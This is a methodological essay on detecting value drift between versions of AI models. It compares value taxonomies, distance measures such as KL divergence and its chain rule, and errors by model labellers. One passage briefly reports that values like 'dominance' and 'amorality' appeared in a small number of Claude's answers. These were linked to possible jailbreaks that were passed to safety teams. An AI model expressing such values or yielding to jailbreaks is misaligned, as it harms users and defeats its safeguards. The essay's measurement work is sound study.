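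A value's prevalence is the percentage of conversations in which it appears, which can be much larger than its share of all labels. "Helpfulness" has a prevalence of 23.4%, but with four labels per conversation, its share is about 6%. Comparing the prevalence for one version with the share for the next would make helpfulness appear to fall by three-quarters even if nothing had changed.

Huang and colleagues found an equivalent in their taxonomy for every value in Schwartz's older theory, although the match is not one to one. Schwartz's "stimulation", for example, corresponds to several categories, including "Intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "Playfulness and humor". Results from the two taxonomies are therefore hard to compare directly, even when their values have similar names.

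### What a broad label merges

A single category for autonomy would combine the patient, team and learner forms with "personal autonomy", a basic right of the individual.

A taxonomy can reasonably group patient autonomy with other forms of autonomy, or with patient wellbeing and other healthcare values. Suppose a new version of a model gives less weight to patients' wishes and more to their health. If the taxonomy groups values by setting, the two changes may cancel out and leave the healthcare total unchanged. If it groups all forms of autonomy together, the autonomy total will fall, as long as no other form rises to compensate. An analyst therefore has to consider which values are grouped together as well as how many categories there are.

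Researchers can group the same specific values under different sets of broader categories. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues show that many of the value labels also fit under those three headings. "Accessibility" belongs to helpfulness, "historical accuracy" to honesty and "patient wellbeing" to harmlessness. Someone checking whether an update has made Claude less honest would probably learn more from this grouping than from the original five categories, and could reuse the existing labels.

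Even a specific label can cover different things. The researchers also labelled the values that users expressed, and "authenticity" was the most common. Users expressed it most often when they wanted marketing content, fiction or material for advancing their careers. Authenticity in an advertisement has little in common with authenticity in a fictional character, but both get the same label even at the finest level of the taxonomy.

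The specific labels can still reveal problems that are not visible in broad categories. A few undesirable values, including "dominance" and "amorality", appeared in Claude's answers, most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 out of 308,210. That is far too few to noticeably affect the total for any of the five categories. The researchers found that these values clustered around particular tasks, and they reported possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) to Anthropic's safety teams.

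### Lists built from dilemmas and from theory

The dilemmas in *Growth First, Care Second?* come from 5,728 posts on four Reddit advice forums, with more than half of the posts from r/AskWomenAdvice. Each post describes a choice between two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the values were "Fulfillment" and "Stability". The researchers then gave the dilemmas to several models and recorded which option each model chose.

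This design suits version comparisons because every model gets the same dilemmas with the same labels, so the list of values stays fixed even when a new version chooses differently. However, each option is labeled with only one value, whereas real decisions often involve several. The researchers also told the models to give no explanation, so the method cannot detect values that appear in how a model gives advice, such as clarity or warmth.

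The paper describes a simpler form of the algorithm, in which the *k*-means groups themselves become the categories and GPT-4o names them. The researchers then merged categories with very similar names. "Perseverance in Love", for example, went into "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment", and finally "Benevolence & Connection".

To check the hierarchy, two of the researchers independently assigned each of 458 randomly sampled specific values to one of the four top categories. They agreed on 423, and the algorithm had made the same choice for 96.7% of those. When the 35 values they disagreed on are included, all three assignments matched for about 89% of the sample. Around one value in nine therefore has a debatable top category, and a change in a common value of this kind could appear in different categories depending on who built the taxonomy. The test also skipped the two middle levels,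 where there are many more categories to confuse.

Moving to four categories also narrowed what the preference scores cover, because the researchers compared only values from different top categories. In r/AskWomenAdvice, the fourth most common conflict was between security and stability. If both belong to "Security & Stability", as their names suggest, the scores leave out every such dilemma, and a model could reverse all its choices between the two without affecting its scores.

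A top-down taxonomy avoids clustering. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) built one from official frameworks and sociological literature for *ABench*, a test of how well models uphold Chinese values under pressure. They divided three broad dimensions (social order, survival guarantee and civilisation progress) into 16 core values and then into 158 specific ones. Harmony, for example, splits into physical-mental harmony and interpersonal harmony. *D2VBench* also has 158 values under three similar headings, so the two benchmarks probably share much of their taxonomy.

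Yang and colleagues added a fourth level only for values with complex meanings, so some branches go deeper than others. This is a sensible use of effort, but the values at the finest level differ quite a lot in breadth. A change in a value divided only once may be harder to interpret than a change in one divided twice.

Experts wrote 2,895 questions for the benchmark, or about 18 for each specific value. Each question gives the model a role, such as a doctor or diplomat, and includes a misleading premise or a logical trap. Writing questions lets researchers test values that users rarely raise in real conversations. However, the experts decided how many questions to write on each value, so the counts don't reflect how often a value matters in practice. Social order accounts for 62% of the questions, which affects the overall scores. GPT-5.1 scored 41.72 out of 100 when every question counted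 equally, but 46.60 when each of the three dimensions counted equally.

None of the 16 core values is mainly about knowledge or reasoning, so the taxonomy has the same gap as Schwartz's theory. This hardly matters in a study of whether a model will defend the rule of law when a user tries to mislead it, but the bottom-up list is better for a general description of how a model's values have changed.

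### Reusing a finished list

An analyst comparing two versions of a model needs the same taxonomy for both. Running the whole pipeline separately on each would produce two hierarchies with different categories, making it hard to tell a change in values from a change in grouping. Huang and colleagues had this problem with their task categories. Fiction writing became "Generate structured creative fiction across diverse literary genres" in one sample and "Creative fiction writing and narrative development across genres" in another. The researchers had to match the categories themselves before they could compare the models.

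Reusing a finished list is simpler, and Huang and colleagues released theirs along with the frequency of each value. According to *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 3,302 of the values to stress-test model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. They generated 43,960 questions that each give a model the chance to express two different values, such as "copyright respect" or "dramatic craft". An automated grader then scores how strongly the answer expresses each one. Although the list came from Claude's conversations, this design can be used to test any company's model, including an unreleased one.

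*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used these scores to rank each model's values. The rankings only sometimes predicted how the models behaved on other questions unrelated to safety, so a detailed list of values does not guarantee that the resulting measurements will predict behavior in new situations.

A fixed list also misses values that were absent from the original conversations. The 2025 list mostly describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its short English labels may not capture values from other cultures well. As a precaution, researchers can let the labeller add new labels alongside the fixed ones and report how often it does so for each version. If the rate rises sharply, the taxonomy needs updating.

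### Value axes

Anthropic reused the list for its July 2026 study, but researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, each covering about ten of the originals. They then collected 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, marking each value as present or absent in every conversation.

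A labeller asked to list values in its own words will tend to mention the most obvious ones, while one that works through a checklist has to decide on every value, including minor ones. The checklist is better for comparing versions because the labeller cannot change its wording from "rigor" to "accuracy". But the two methods would give different frequencies for the same conversations, so the figures from 2025 and 2026 do not form a single series.

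The second change was to replace the upper levels of the hierarchy with four value axes. A value axis is a number line between two groups of values, which the researchers derived from the values that tend to appear together. Conversations with the label "warm", for example, often also have "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" and "accurate". Anthropic describes the technique only as dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that summarise many measurements with a few. In the best-known method, principal component analysis, every value has a weight on every axis, and the position of a conversation is

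position = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₃₉*x*₃₃₉,

where *x* is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent, and *w* is the value's weight. Values at one end of the axis have positive weights and those at the other end have negative ones.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
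| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, warmth, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking, user empowerment | Brevity, compliance, respect for preferences |
| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization |

The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Controlling for users' values matters because Claude often repeats them. In the 2025 data, when Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. Without this control, one version of Claude could seem to value efficiency more than another only because its users did.

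Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation across conversations that remains after these controls, as The Decoder explains. If the 339 values varied independently and on the same scale, four axes would capture little more than 1%, so the axes reflect real patterns in which values appear together. But they leave out the other 85%. They also summarise differences between conversations in general, which may not match the differences between two versions of a model.

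In the 2025 hierarchy, each value has one parent, and the parent's count is the sum of its children's counts. The axes are not another level above the 339 values, because one value can contribute to several axes. Transparency is among the main contributors to both rigor and candor, and accommodation contributes to both deference and brevity. If a new version expresses more transparency, it may therefore move on two axes at once, and an analyst who treated these as two separate findings would be counting one change twice.

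A position on an axis also reflects the balance between two groups of values, not how strongly either is expressed. Suppose, for simplicity, that warmth and encouragement each have a weight of −1, and rigor and accuracy each have a weight of +1. A conversation that expresses all four values has a position of 0, and so does one that expresses none. A new version of a model could therefore become both warmer and more rigorous without changing position. In a nested taxonomy with separate categories for warmth and rigor, the same change would appear as an increase in both.

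The two ends of an axis are not always opposites. The Decoder reports that deference tended to trade off against caution, and warmth against rigor, but a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. A stable position on either of the last two axes is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because both values could have risen or fallen together.

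Finally, most values hardly affect the axes. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average, and a few contribute most of the total. A large change in a minor value would barely alter a model's position, whereas in a nested taxonomy it would at least count toward its parent category's total. The 339 labels avoid these problems because an analyst can count them individually or group them into ordinary categories. The axes are more useful as a summary of broad style, as long as the analyst calculates the weights once and applies them to both versions. If each version had its own weights, the same position could represent a different mix of values.

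## Calculating change at each level of the taxonomy

After measuring both versions with the same taxonomy, an analyst can calculate how much changed at each level. The calculation depends on the kind of data. To merge specific values into a broad category, the analyst adds their shares or averages their questionnaire scores. Prevalences can't be combined in either way, because one conversation can contain several values. The same result at the broad level can therefore mean different things for different kinds of data.

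### Two measures of distance between shares

If *p* stands for the older version's shares of the value labels and *q* for the newer version's, the simplest measure of change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

distance = ½ (|*q*₁ − *p*₁| + |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + …)

Shares always add up to 100%, so any rise is matched by an equal fall elsewhere, and the sum counts each movement twice. The formula halves the sum to correct for this. A distance of 10 percentage points means at least 10 in every 100 labels would have to change to turn the older version's shares into the newer version's.

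The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

*D* = *q*₁ ln(*q*₁/*p*₁) + *q*₂ ln(*q*₂/*p*₂) + …

*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) describes relative entropy as the waste that results from encoding one language with a system designed for another. Suppose a code gives the shortest names to the older version's most common values. Relative entropy is the average extra length per label when the newer version's values are labeled with that code instead of one designed for them. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different.

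In an invented comparison, two of Schwartz's basic values trade places while everything else stays the same.

| | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 25% | 15% | −10 points |
| Universalism | 15% | 25% | +10 points |
| Self-transcendence (their parent) | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| All other values | 60% | 60% | 0 |

At the coarse level, the shares of self-transcendence and every other category are unchanged, so both measures are zero. At the fine level, the total variation distance is ½ (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points. The divergence is 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.15) = −0.077 + 0.128, or about 0.051 nats. Values that kept the same share contribute nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

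### Why merging never increases the distance

Merging child values into a parent cannot increase total variation distance. If one child changes by *a* and another by *b*, they contribute |*a*| + |*b*| to the sum before merging. The parent contributes |*a* + *b*|, which is the same if both children move in the same direction and smaller if they move in opposite directions. Under each parent, merging reduces the distance by the smaller of the children's total rise and total fall. In the example, both were 10 points, so all 10 disappeared.

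The distance at the finest level is therefore an upper limit for every grouping of the same values. If the fine distance is 1 point, no set of categories can produce a larger one. A large fine distance is less informative about the coarse level, because the coarse distance depends on which values share a parent category. If the taxonomy had grouped benevolence with tradition and universalism with self-direction, the same data would have shown the full 10 points at the coarse level.

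The divergence has the same property, and the proof also reveals where the change took place. A child's share is its parent's share multiplied by the child's fraction of the parent. Benevolence at 25% is 40% × 0.625, for example. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the ratio for each child splits into one part for the parent and another for the child's place within it. Adding these up over all the children gives the chain rule:

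total divergence = divergence between parents + sum over parents of (parent's share × divergence within that parent)

The last term weights each parent category by its share in the newer version, because the formula for *D* weights each logarithm by *q*. A category that the newer version rarely uses therefore adds little to that term, even if the mix within the category has changed completely.

Divergence is never negative. For any positive *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, so −*D*, the sum of *q* ln(*p*/*q*), is at most the sum of *p* − *q*. That sum is never above zero, since both sets of shares add up to 1. The terms for change within parents are therefore zero or positive, so the divergence between parents cannot exceed the total.

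In the example, benevolence fell from 62.5% to 37.5% of self-transcendence, and universalism rose from 37.5% to 62.5%. The divergence between those two mixes is 0.128 nats. Multiplying it by self-transcendence's 40% share gives 0.051 nats, the entire fine-level divergence, so all the change is within-category.

Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science use the chain rule to derive a more general result, the data processing inequality. If two distributions are transformed by the same rule, the divergence between them cannot increase. Merging values into categories is one such rule. The rule may also involve chance or split a value between categories, so the result still holds if an analyst counts half of hedonism under openness to change and half under self-enhancement. The guarantee does not apply if the analyst builds a separate hierarchy for each version, because the rule must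 be the same for both.

### Dividing a change into between and within

In real comparisons, parent categories usually change too, unlike in the exchange between benevolence and universalism. Suppose benevolence falls from 25% to 18% and universalism rises from 15% to 28%. Their parent, self-transcendence, then rises from 40% to 46%. The remaining values fall from 60% to 54% in total, and each loses a tenth of its share, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

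| | Total variation distance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Between parents | 6 points | 0.007 nats |
| Within self-transcendence | – | 0.051 nats |
| Fine level, total | 13 points | 0.059 nats |

An analyst working only at the coarse level would correctly report that self-transcendence gained 6 points. Readers would probably assume that benevolence gained too, but it lost more than a quarter of its share. About 87% of the divergence lies within the category. Total variation distance has no exact chain rule, but subtracting the coarse distance from the fine distance gives the 7 points that cancelled out, which match the fall in benevolence.

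The divergence is also sensitive to a kind of change that total variation distance does not distinguish. The first example, in which benevolence and universalism swap shares, illustrates this when both are divided into refined values.

| Refined value | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 15% | 12% |
| Benevolence: dependability | 10% | 3% |
| Universalism: concern | 5% | 5% |
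| Universalism: nature | 5% | 15% |
| Universalism: tolerance | 5% | 5% |

Both parts of benevolence have fallen and no part of universalism has, so no changes cancel out within either basic value. The total variation distance is therefore 10 points for the refined values, as it was for the basic ones. But the divergence doubles from 0.051 to 0.102 nats, because dependability has fallen much more steeply than caring and all of the growth in universalism is in nature.

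Total variation distance is easier to explain, and here it shows that the basic values already account for the full amount of movement. The divergence shows that the mix within each basic value has also changed. The divergence, or simply the list of refined values, is more useful for deciding whether a report on the ten basic values would leave out anything important.

The chain rule works for any number of levels, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchy, the total divergence across 3,307 values would be the divergence across the 5 top categories plus the further divergence at each finer level (26 categories, 266 categories and 3,307 values). None of these additions can be negative. An analyst comparing model versions can therefore divide the total among the four levels to show where most of the change becomes visible.

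Leinster proves that relative entropy and its constant multiples are the only measures that satisfy the chain rule and three weak conditions: identical distributions have a divergence of zero, the order of the categories makes no difference, and the measure is measurable, a technical requirement much weaker than continuity. An analyst who wants this exact division into change between and within categories therefore has essentially no alternative formula.

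The divergence depends on direction, so measuring the older version against the newer one in the example where self-transcendence rises gives 0.052 nats instead of 0.059. The analyst should use the same direction throughout. A more serious drawback is that the divergence becomes infinite if even one value in the newer version is absent from the older one, as Leinster notes. This will hardly ever happen with five categories, but it is almost certain with thousands of rare values.

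A common remedy is to add a small amount, such as half a label, to the count of every value in both versions. The analyst should do this only at the finest level, then sum the adjusted counts to get the parent counts. If half a label were added separately at each level, the parents would no longer equal the sum of their children, and the chain rule would fail. Another remedy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each version with the average of the two and takes the mean of the two resulting divergences. It is never infinite, gives the same result in either direction, and still cannot increase when values merge. For the swap between benevolence and universalism, it is 0.013 nats.

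Under either measure, results at different levels depend on each other, so they cannot be compared as if they came from separate experiments. The fine-level figure is always at least as large as the coarse-level one, so a larger fine-level figure is not in itself a finding, and sampling error inflates it further because there are more categories. A change in a coarse category guarantees that the share of at least one value within it has changed, but possibly not by much. For example, a 6-point gain in self-transcendence may consist of 1-point gains in six specific values, each of which an analyst could dismiss as noise if they looked at it alone.

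### Questionnaire scores

On a questionnaire such as the PVQ-RR, a broad value's score is an average, so its change is the weighted average of its children's changes. The weights reflect the number of items behind each child. In another invented comparison, the newer version rates achievement 0.60 points higher than the older version did, but rates dominance and resources 0.30 points lower. Each of these refined values has three items, so they count equally:

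change in self-enhancement = (0.60 − 0.30 − 0.30) / 3 = 0

At the level of the ten basic values, achievement rises by 0.60 and power, the average of dominance and resources, falls by 0.30. Power has six items and achievement has three, so power must count twice as much for every item to have equal weight. Self-enhancement does not change under that weighting, but it rises by 0.15 if the two basic values are weighted equally. Either weighting is a defensible definition of self-enhancement, but switching between them can create or remove a change, so the analyst should use the same weights for both versions and report them.

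A parent's average cannot change by more than the child that changed most. If self-enhancement rises by 0.20, at least one refined value under it must have risen by 0.20 or more. This guarantee is stronger than the one for shares, where many small changes can add up to a large change in the parent. But refined values can change without changing the parent's average. In the example, the three refined values changed by an average of 0.40 points, regardless of direction, while self-enhancement did not change.

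Centring, which subtracts a respondent's average rating from every score, also complicates the calculation because it can change a value's score when none of that value's ratings has changed. Suppose a new version raises its ratings for the three items about nature from 4 to 6 and answers the other 54 items as before. The average over all 57 items rises by 6/57, or 0.105. The centred score for nature therefore rises by 1.895 instead of 2, and the scores for the other 18 refined values each fall by 0.105.

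Merging the values into higher-order values makes the falls larger relative to the rise in nature. Self-transcendence contains nature and four values that each fell by 0.105, so its centred score rises by (1.895 − 0.421) / 5, or 0.295. Every higher-order value that does not contain nature falls by 0.105. At the fine level, the largest rise is 18 times the size of the falls, and most analysts would recognise a change confined to nature. At the coarse level, it is less than 3 times their size, and analysts could easily mistake the result for a general turn away from self-enhancement, conservation and openness to change. The uncentred averages rule out that interpretation, since self-transcendence rises by 0.40 and the others do not change.

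Shares have the same limitation because they add up to 100%. If a model produces 400 value labels per 100 conversations, a value with 40 of them has a share of 10%. If a new version adds 40 labels for other values and changes nothing else, that value's share drops to 9.1% even though its prevalence has not changed.

### A precedent from personality research

Psychologists have long dealt with cancellation in people's scores. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined 92 samples from studies that followed people over time. This meta-analysis used six trait categories instead of the usual five broad traits because it split extraversion into social dominance, which is roughly assertiveness and confidence with other people, and social vitality, which is closer to sociability and energy.

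The two parts of extraversion developed differently. People became more socially dominant, especially between the ages of 20 and 40, while their social vitality increased in adolescence and declined in old age. A single extraversion score averages the two, so it could show little change between the ages of 20 and 75 in people who had become more assertive but less sociable.

These changes mostly happened decades apart, so whether they cancel out depends on the interval as well as the category. Comparing people at 20 and 40 would mainly pick up the rise in dominance, and extraversion would probably go up. Changes in models can also cancel out over time. If one update makes a model more concerned with achievement and a later one makes it less concerned with power, each will register as a change in self-enhancement, but comparing the first release with the last may show no change. Comparing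 consecutive releases avoids this problem, but can still miss opposite changes within a single update.

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) extended this kind of research to Schwartz's values, comparing age groups among 80,814 people at three levels of the hierarchy. As PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* points out, the researchers compared different people at different ages, so some of the differences may be due to generation rather than ageing. Reporting all three levels does not solve this problem, because the chain rule and the averaging formula show where a difference lies in the taxonomy but do not identify its cause.

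### Prevalence

Prevalence counts conversations instead of labels, and a parent value appears in a conversation if at least one of its children does. For two children, this gives

parent's prevalence = first child's prevalence + second child's prevalence − percentage of conversations with both.

The formula subtracts the overlap because it would otherwise count those conversations twice. The parent's figure therefore depends on how often the children appear together, which can't be determined from the children's own figures. An example uses two samples of 1,000 conversations, one from each version, and a parent value whose only children are warmth and encouragement.

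| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with both values | 100 | 0 |
| Conversations with warmth only | 0 | 100 |
| Conversations with encouragement only | 0 | 100 |
| Conversations with neither | 900 | 800 |
| Prevalence of warmth | 10% | 10% |
| Prevalence of encouragement | 10% | 10% |
| Prevalence of the parent | 10% | 20% |

Neither child's prevalence has changed, but the parent's has doubled. A change in prevalence at a coarse level therefore doesn't imply a change at a finer one, and an analyst who checked only the specific values would have missed a real difference. The older version gave both kinds of emotional support together in a tenth of its conversations, while the newer one gives just one kind at a time in a fifth of them. Comparing shares of labels would also have missed this, since both versions produced 200 labels, half for each value.

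The overlap is large in real data. In Huang and colleagues' sample, the prevalences of the ten most common values add up to 124%, so many conversations must contain more than one of them. A category made up of only "helpfulness" (23.4%) and "professionalism" (22.9%) could have a prevalence anywhere from 23.4%, if professionalism appeared only alongside helpfulness, to 46.3%, if the two never appeared together. The category's prevalence could therefore nearly double without any change in the prevalence of either value.

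A parent value can also show no change when one of its children rises and none falls, which is impossible for shares. Suppose one child appears in 20% of conversations and the other in 5%, always alongside the first. If the second child triples to 15% but still appears only alongside the first, the parent stays at 20%.

This problem gets worse as categories get broader, because their prevalence approaches 100% and has little room to rise. In the sample, 1.4% of conversations contained no value at all, so a category that covered every value would have a prevalence of 98.6%. If a new version of the model expressed twice as many values in each conversation, that prevalence would barely change. For a few very broad categories, shares or the average number of labels per conversation are usually more informative than prevalence.

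To detect changes in overlap, an analyst can add up the children's prevalences and divide by the parent's. The result is the average number of different child values in each conversation that contains the parent. In the table for warmth and encouragement, this average falls from 20/10 = 2 to 20/20 = 1. By reporting it next to the parent's prevalence, an analyst can tell whether the parent became more common because the model expresses the child values more often or because those values appear together less often.

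The failure of the rule does not contradict the data processing inequality, which applies to complete distributions and not to a list of separate prevalences. If the analyst recorded the full combination of values in each conversation, those combinations would determine the parent's prevalence exactly, so the prevalence could not change unless the distribution of combinations did. Hundreds of values produce far too many combinations to count, but the calculation is easy for a parent with two or three children.

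### Value axes

If a value axis is a weighted sum of the labels, as in principal component analysis, a version's average position on the axis is the sum of each value's prevalence multiplied by its weight. Overlap does not affect this sum. If the weights are fixed, the average position cannot change unless the prevalence of at least one value changes.

An unchanged position is much weaker evidence, because changes in values can offset one another, even when the values are at the same end of an axis. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 on some axis and transparency a weight of 0.3. If accuracy falls from 20% to 15% of conversations and transparency rises from 20% to 30%, the position changes by 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0. Any two values with nonzero weights on an axis can offset each other, whereas in a nested taxonomy only values that share a parent can. With 339 values and four axes,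 there are 335 independent directions in which a model could change without moving on any axis.

In the study by Anthropic, four axes capture 15% of the variation across conversations. This figure does not measure how much of the difference between two versions the axes capture, because most of the variation across conversations is among conversations with the same model.

Differences between models account for about 3% of the variance on the axis from deference to caution, and differences among conversations with the same model account for the other 97%. The published positions are 0.14 standard deviations towards deference for Sonnet 4.6, 0.09 towards deference for Opus 4.6, and 0.24 towards caution for Opus 4.7. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so the variance between them is the average of the squared positions, (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3, or about 0.028.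 The total variance is 1 because the positions are measured in standard deviations. Anthropic likewise describes the differences between models as detectable but small relative to the variation across conversations.

The 15% almost entirely reflects differences between conversations, so the axes could capture a much larger or smaller share of the difference between model versions. Suppose conversations vary widely in formality, with a standard deviation of 3, and only slightly in patience, with a standard deviation of 1. Formality accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variation, so an analyst who wants a single axis would keep formality and drop patience. That axis would capture all of the difference if an update changed only formality, but none of it if the update changed only patience.

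The same problem occurs in medical research. *Feature Learning and Classification in Neuroimaging* (2018), on predicting cognitive impairment from brain scans, warns that the components with the most variance may not help separate two populations, because the group averages may differ little along them. It recommends judging components by the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single axis is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. A gap of 1 unit in patience is one standard deviation, but the same gap in formality is a third of one. By this standard, patience is better for telling the two versions apart, although it accounts for a tenth of the variation.

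An analyst who has the underlying labels does not need to guess how much the axes miss. If the axes are perpendicular and of unit length, as they are in principal component analysis, and the values have not been rescaled, then

captured share = sum of squared changes in position on the four axes / sum of squared changes in prevalence across the 339 values.

If the squared changes add up to 0.002 for the axes and 0.010 for the values, the axes capture 20% of the difference between the versions. The other 80% is in the directions that the summary discards, and the analyst can identify the values responsible by listing those with the largest changes in prevalence. If the analyst has adjusted the positions for task or topic, the prevalences need the same adjustment for the two sums to be comparable.

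The table below shows what a result at one level implies about another. It applies when the figures are exact and the taxonomy, weights and scoring rules are the same for both versions. For value axes, the "coarse level" is the position on an axis and the "fine level" is the prevalence of individual values.

| Kind of data | The coarse level has changed | The coarse level has not changed | No individual fine figure has changed |
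|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | At least one child's share has changed, but each change may be small | Children may have moved in opposite directions | No parent has changed |
| Questionnaire scores | At least one child has changed by at least as much as the parent | Children may have moved in opposite directions | No parent has changed |
| Prevalence | The children may have changed, or only how often they appear together | Children may have moved in opposite directions or even in the same direction | A parent may still have changed |
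| Value axes | The prevalence of at least one value has changed | Values may have changed in ways that offset one another or that the axes discard | No position has changed |

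## Checking for changes caused by the measuring method

Results for two versions of a model can differ even if the versions behave identically, because the analyst may have switched labellers, regrouped the values, sampled conversations from different users or asked questions in a new way. These changes cause systematic errors, which push the results in a particular direction, so collecting more data doesn't reduce them as it does random error. The level of the taxonomy affected depends on the change. For example, switching labellers mainly affects the results for specific values, while regrouping mainly affects those for broad categories.

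### Labellers that confuse similar values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on labelling errors. The study tested 21 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The models had to choose the three values that best fitted each text and rank them. One model often failed to give a usable answer, so the main analysis covers the other 20. These ranked the correct value first 68.3% of the time and included it in their three choices 89.2% of the time.

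The correct label is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers used labels on which two other models had agreed, then had two people label every text independently. Both people confirmed the label for 611 texts and at least one did for 950, but the two chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Accuracy was still only 70.6% on the 611 texts that both people confirmed, so ambiguous texts don't explain most of the errors. The texts were also unusually clear examples, so a labeller might do worse on ordinary conversations. It might do better with a fuller prompt, since the models being tested saw only the names of the values, while the human annotators had definitions and examples.

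Many of the models' errors ran mostly in one direction. They read universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9%. They tended to take concern for everyone as care for particular people, so they could mistake a demand for equal access for charity. They also read conformity as security much more often than the reverse (16.5% against 1.9%), and likewise tradition as conformity (13.7% against 2.3%). Each of these pairs belongs to a single higher-order value, so these errors disappear at the coarse level of the taxonomy.

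Accuracy was therefore higher for the four higher-order values, at 82.0%. But 55.5% of the wrong answers fell under the wrong higher-order value, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle can belong to different ones. For example, the models often labelled security as power. The errors did not cancel out, so overall the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8.

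Universalism made up 5.8% of the models' answers when it should have made up 10%, an error of 4.2 points. Its parent category, self-transcendence, was 1.8 points too low. The coarse level was more accurate in this case, but an error of 1.8 points is still too large for an analyst who wants to detect a change of 2 or 3 points.

If the same labeller makes the same errors on both versions, it cannot create drift where there is none. It can still distort a real change. Suppose 10% of all labels should move from benevolence to universalism. The models recognised 47.5% of the universalism texts and 81.8% of the benevolence texts, so at their error rates the analyst would see

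universalism: 10 × (0.475 − 0.029) = +4.5 points

benevolence: 10 × (0.029 + 0.152 − 0.705)

 = −5.2 points

In the second line, 0.029 is the fraction of benevolence texts that the models read as universalism, 0.152 is roughly the fraction they read as anything else, and 0.705 is the fraction of universalism texts that they did not read as benevolence. The exchange appears about half its real size. Self-transcendence also appears to fall by 0.8 points, although its true share has not changed.

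The labeller's error rates may also differ between model versions. If a new version illustrates general principles with stories about individuals, the same labeller may misread more of its universalism as benevolence. An analyst can check for this by having people label a sample of responses from each version, without telling them which version each response came from, and comparing the labeller's error rates between versions.

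### Changing the labeller

Chetvergov and colleagues found that models differ greatly in which values they confuse. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, far above the average. In a hypothetical comparison, two versions of a model express exactly the same values, including universalism. An analyst labels the older version's answers with a model that makes this mistake 30% of the time, and the newer version's answers with one that makes it 80% of the time. Even if neither labeller makes any other mistake, the newer version will appear to express less universalism and more benevolence.

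| | True share, both versions | Older version, first labeller | Newer version, second labeller | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 20% | 26% | 36% | +10 points |
| Universalism | 20% | 14% | 4% | −10 points |
| Self-transcendence (their parent) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| All other values | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

No calculation on these shares could distinguish this result from a within-category change. The simplest remedy is to relabel the older version's conversations with the second labeller, which would give 4% for universalism in both versions. If those conversations no longer exist, the analyst can estimate each labeller's error rate from texts labelled by people and correct the shares. Here, 14% divided by 0.7 and 4% divided by 0.2 both give 20%. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any sampling error by five, so the correction works poorly for a labeller with a high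 error rate.

Changing the labeller can also create false drift at the coarse level. GLM-4.7-Flash labelled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction, which belongs to a different parent category. If achievement made up 10% of the labels, switching to this model from one without that error would move about 4 percentage points from self-enhancement to openness to change.

Replacing a labeller with another model from the same family does little to prevent changes caused by the measuring method. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the models' patterns of confusion and found an average similarity of 0.634 within families and 0.621 between them, where 1 means identical. An analyst should therefore treat an updated release of a labeller as a new labeller.

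The settings matter as well as the model. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained classifiers to find the 19 refined values in 74,000 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Such a classifier gives each value a probability, and a value usually counts as present if its probability is above 0.5. This cut-off undercounts rare values, such as humility and hedonism. Adjusting the cut-off alone raised the average score across values from 0.282 to 0.315, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections. Their best combination of classifiers reached only 0.332. An analyst who improved the cut-off between measuring two versions of a language model could easily find more humility in the newer one, with little change in common values.

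A similar problem arises when researchers ask a model to rate how strongly a text expresses a value. *VALUEFLOW* reports that, in an experiment with 10,000 texts per value, different models rated the same text anywhere from strongly negative to positive, and rewording the prompt changed the ratings. Rankings of texts against one another were steadier and agreed better with human annotations. This suggests that researchers comparing model versions should show the labeller both versions' answers together, in random order and without version names.

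When labellers choose their own words, a change of labeller is most likely to look like value drift at the finest level. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that using a model to merge very similar labels cut a list of 3,302 values to 2,940, so about one label in nine was close to a duplicate. A new labeller could write "technical competence" where the old one wrote "technical excellence", and both values would appear to change. Merging near-synonyms before the comparison removes most of this effect.

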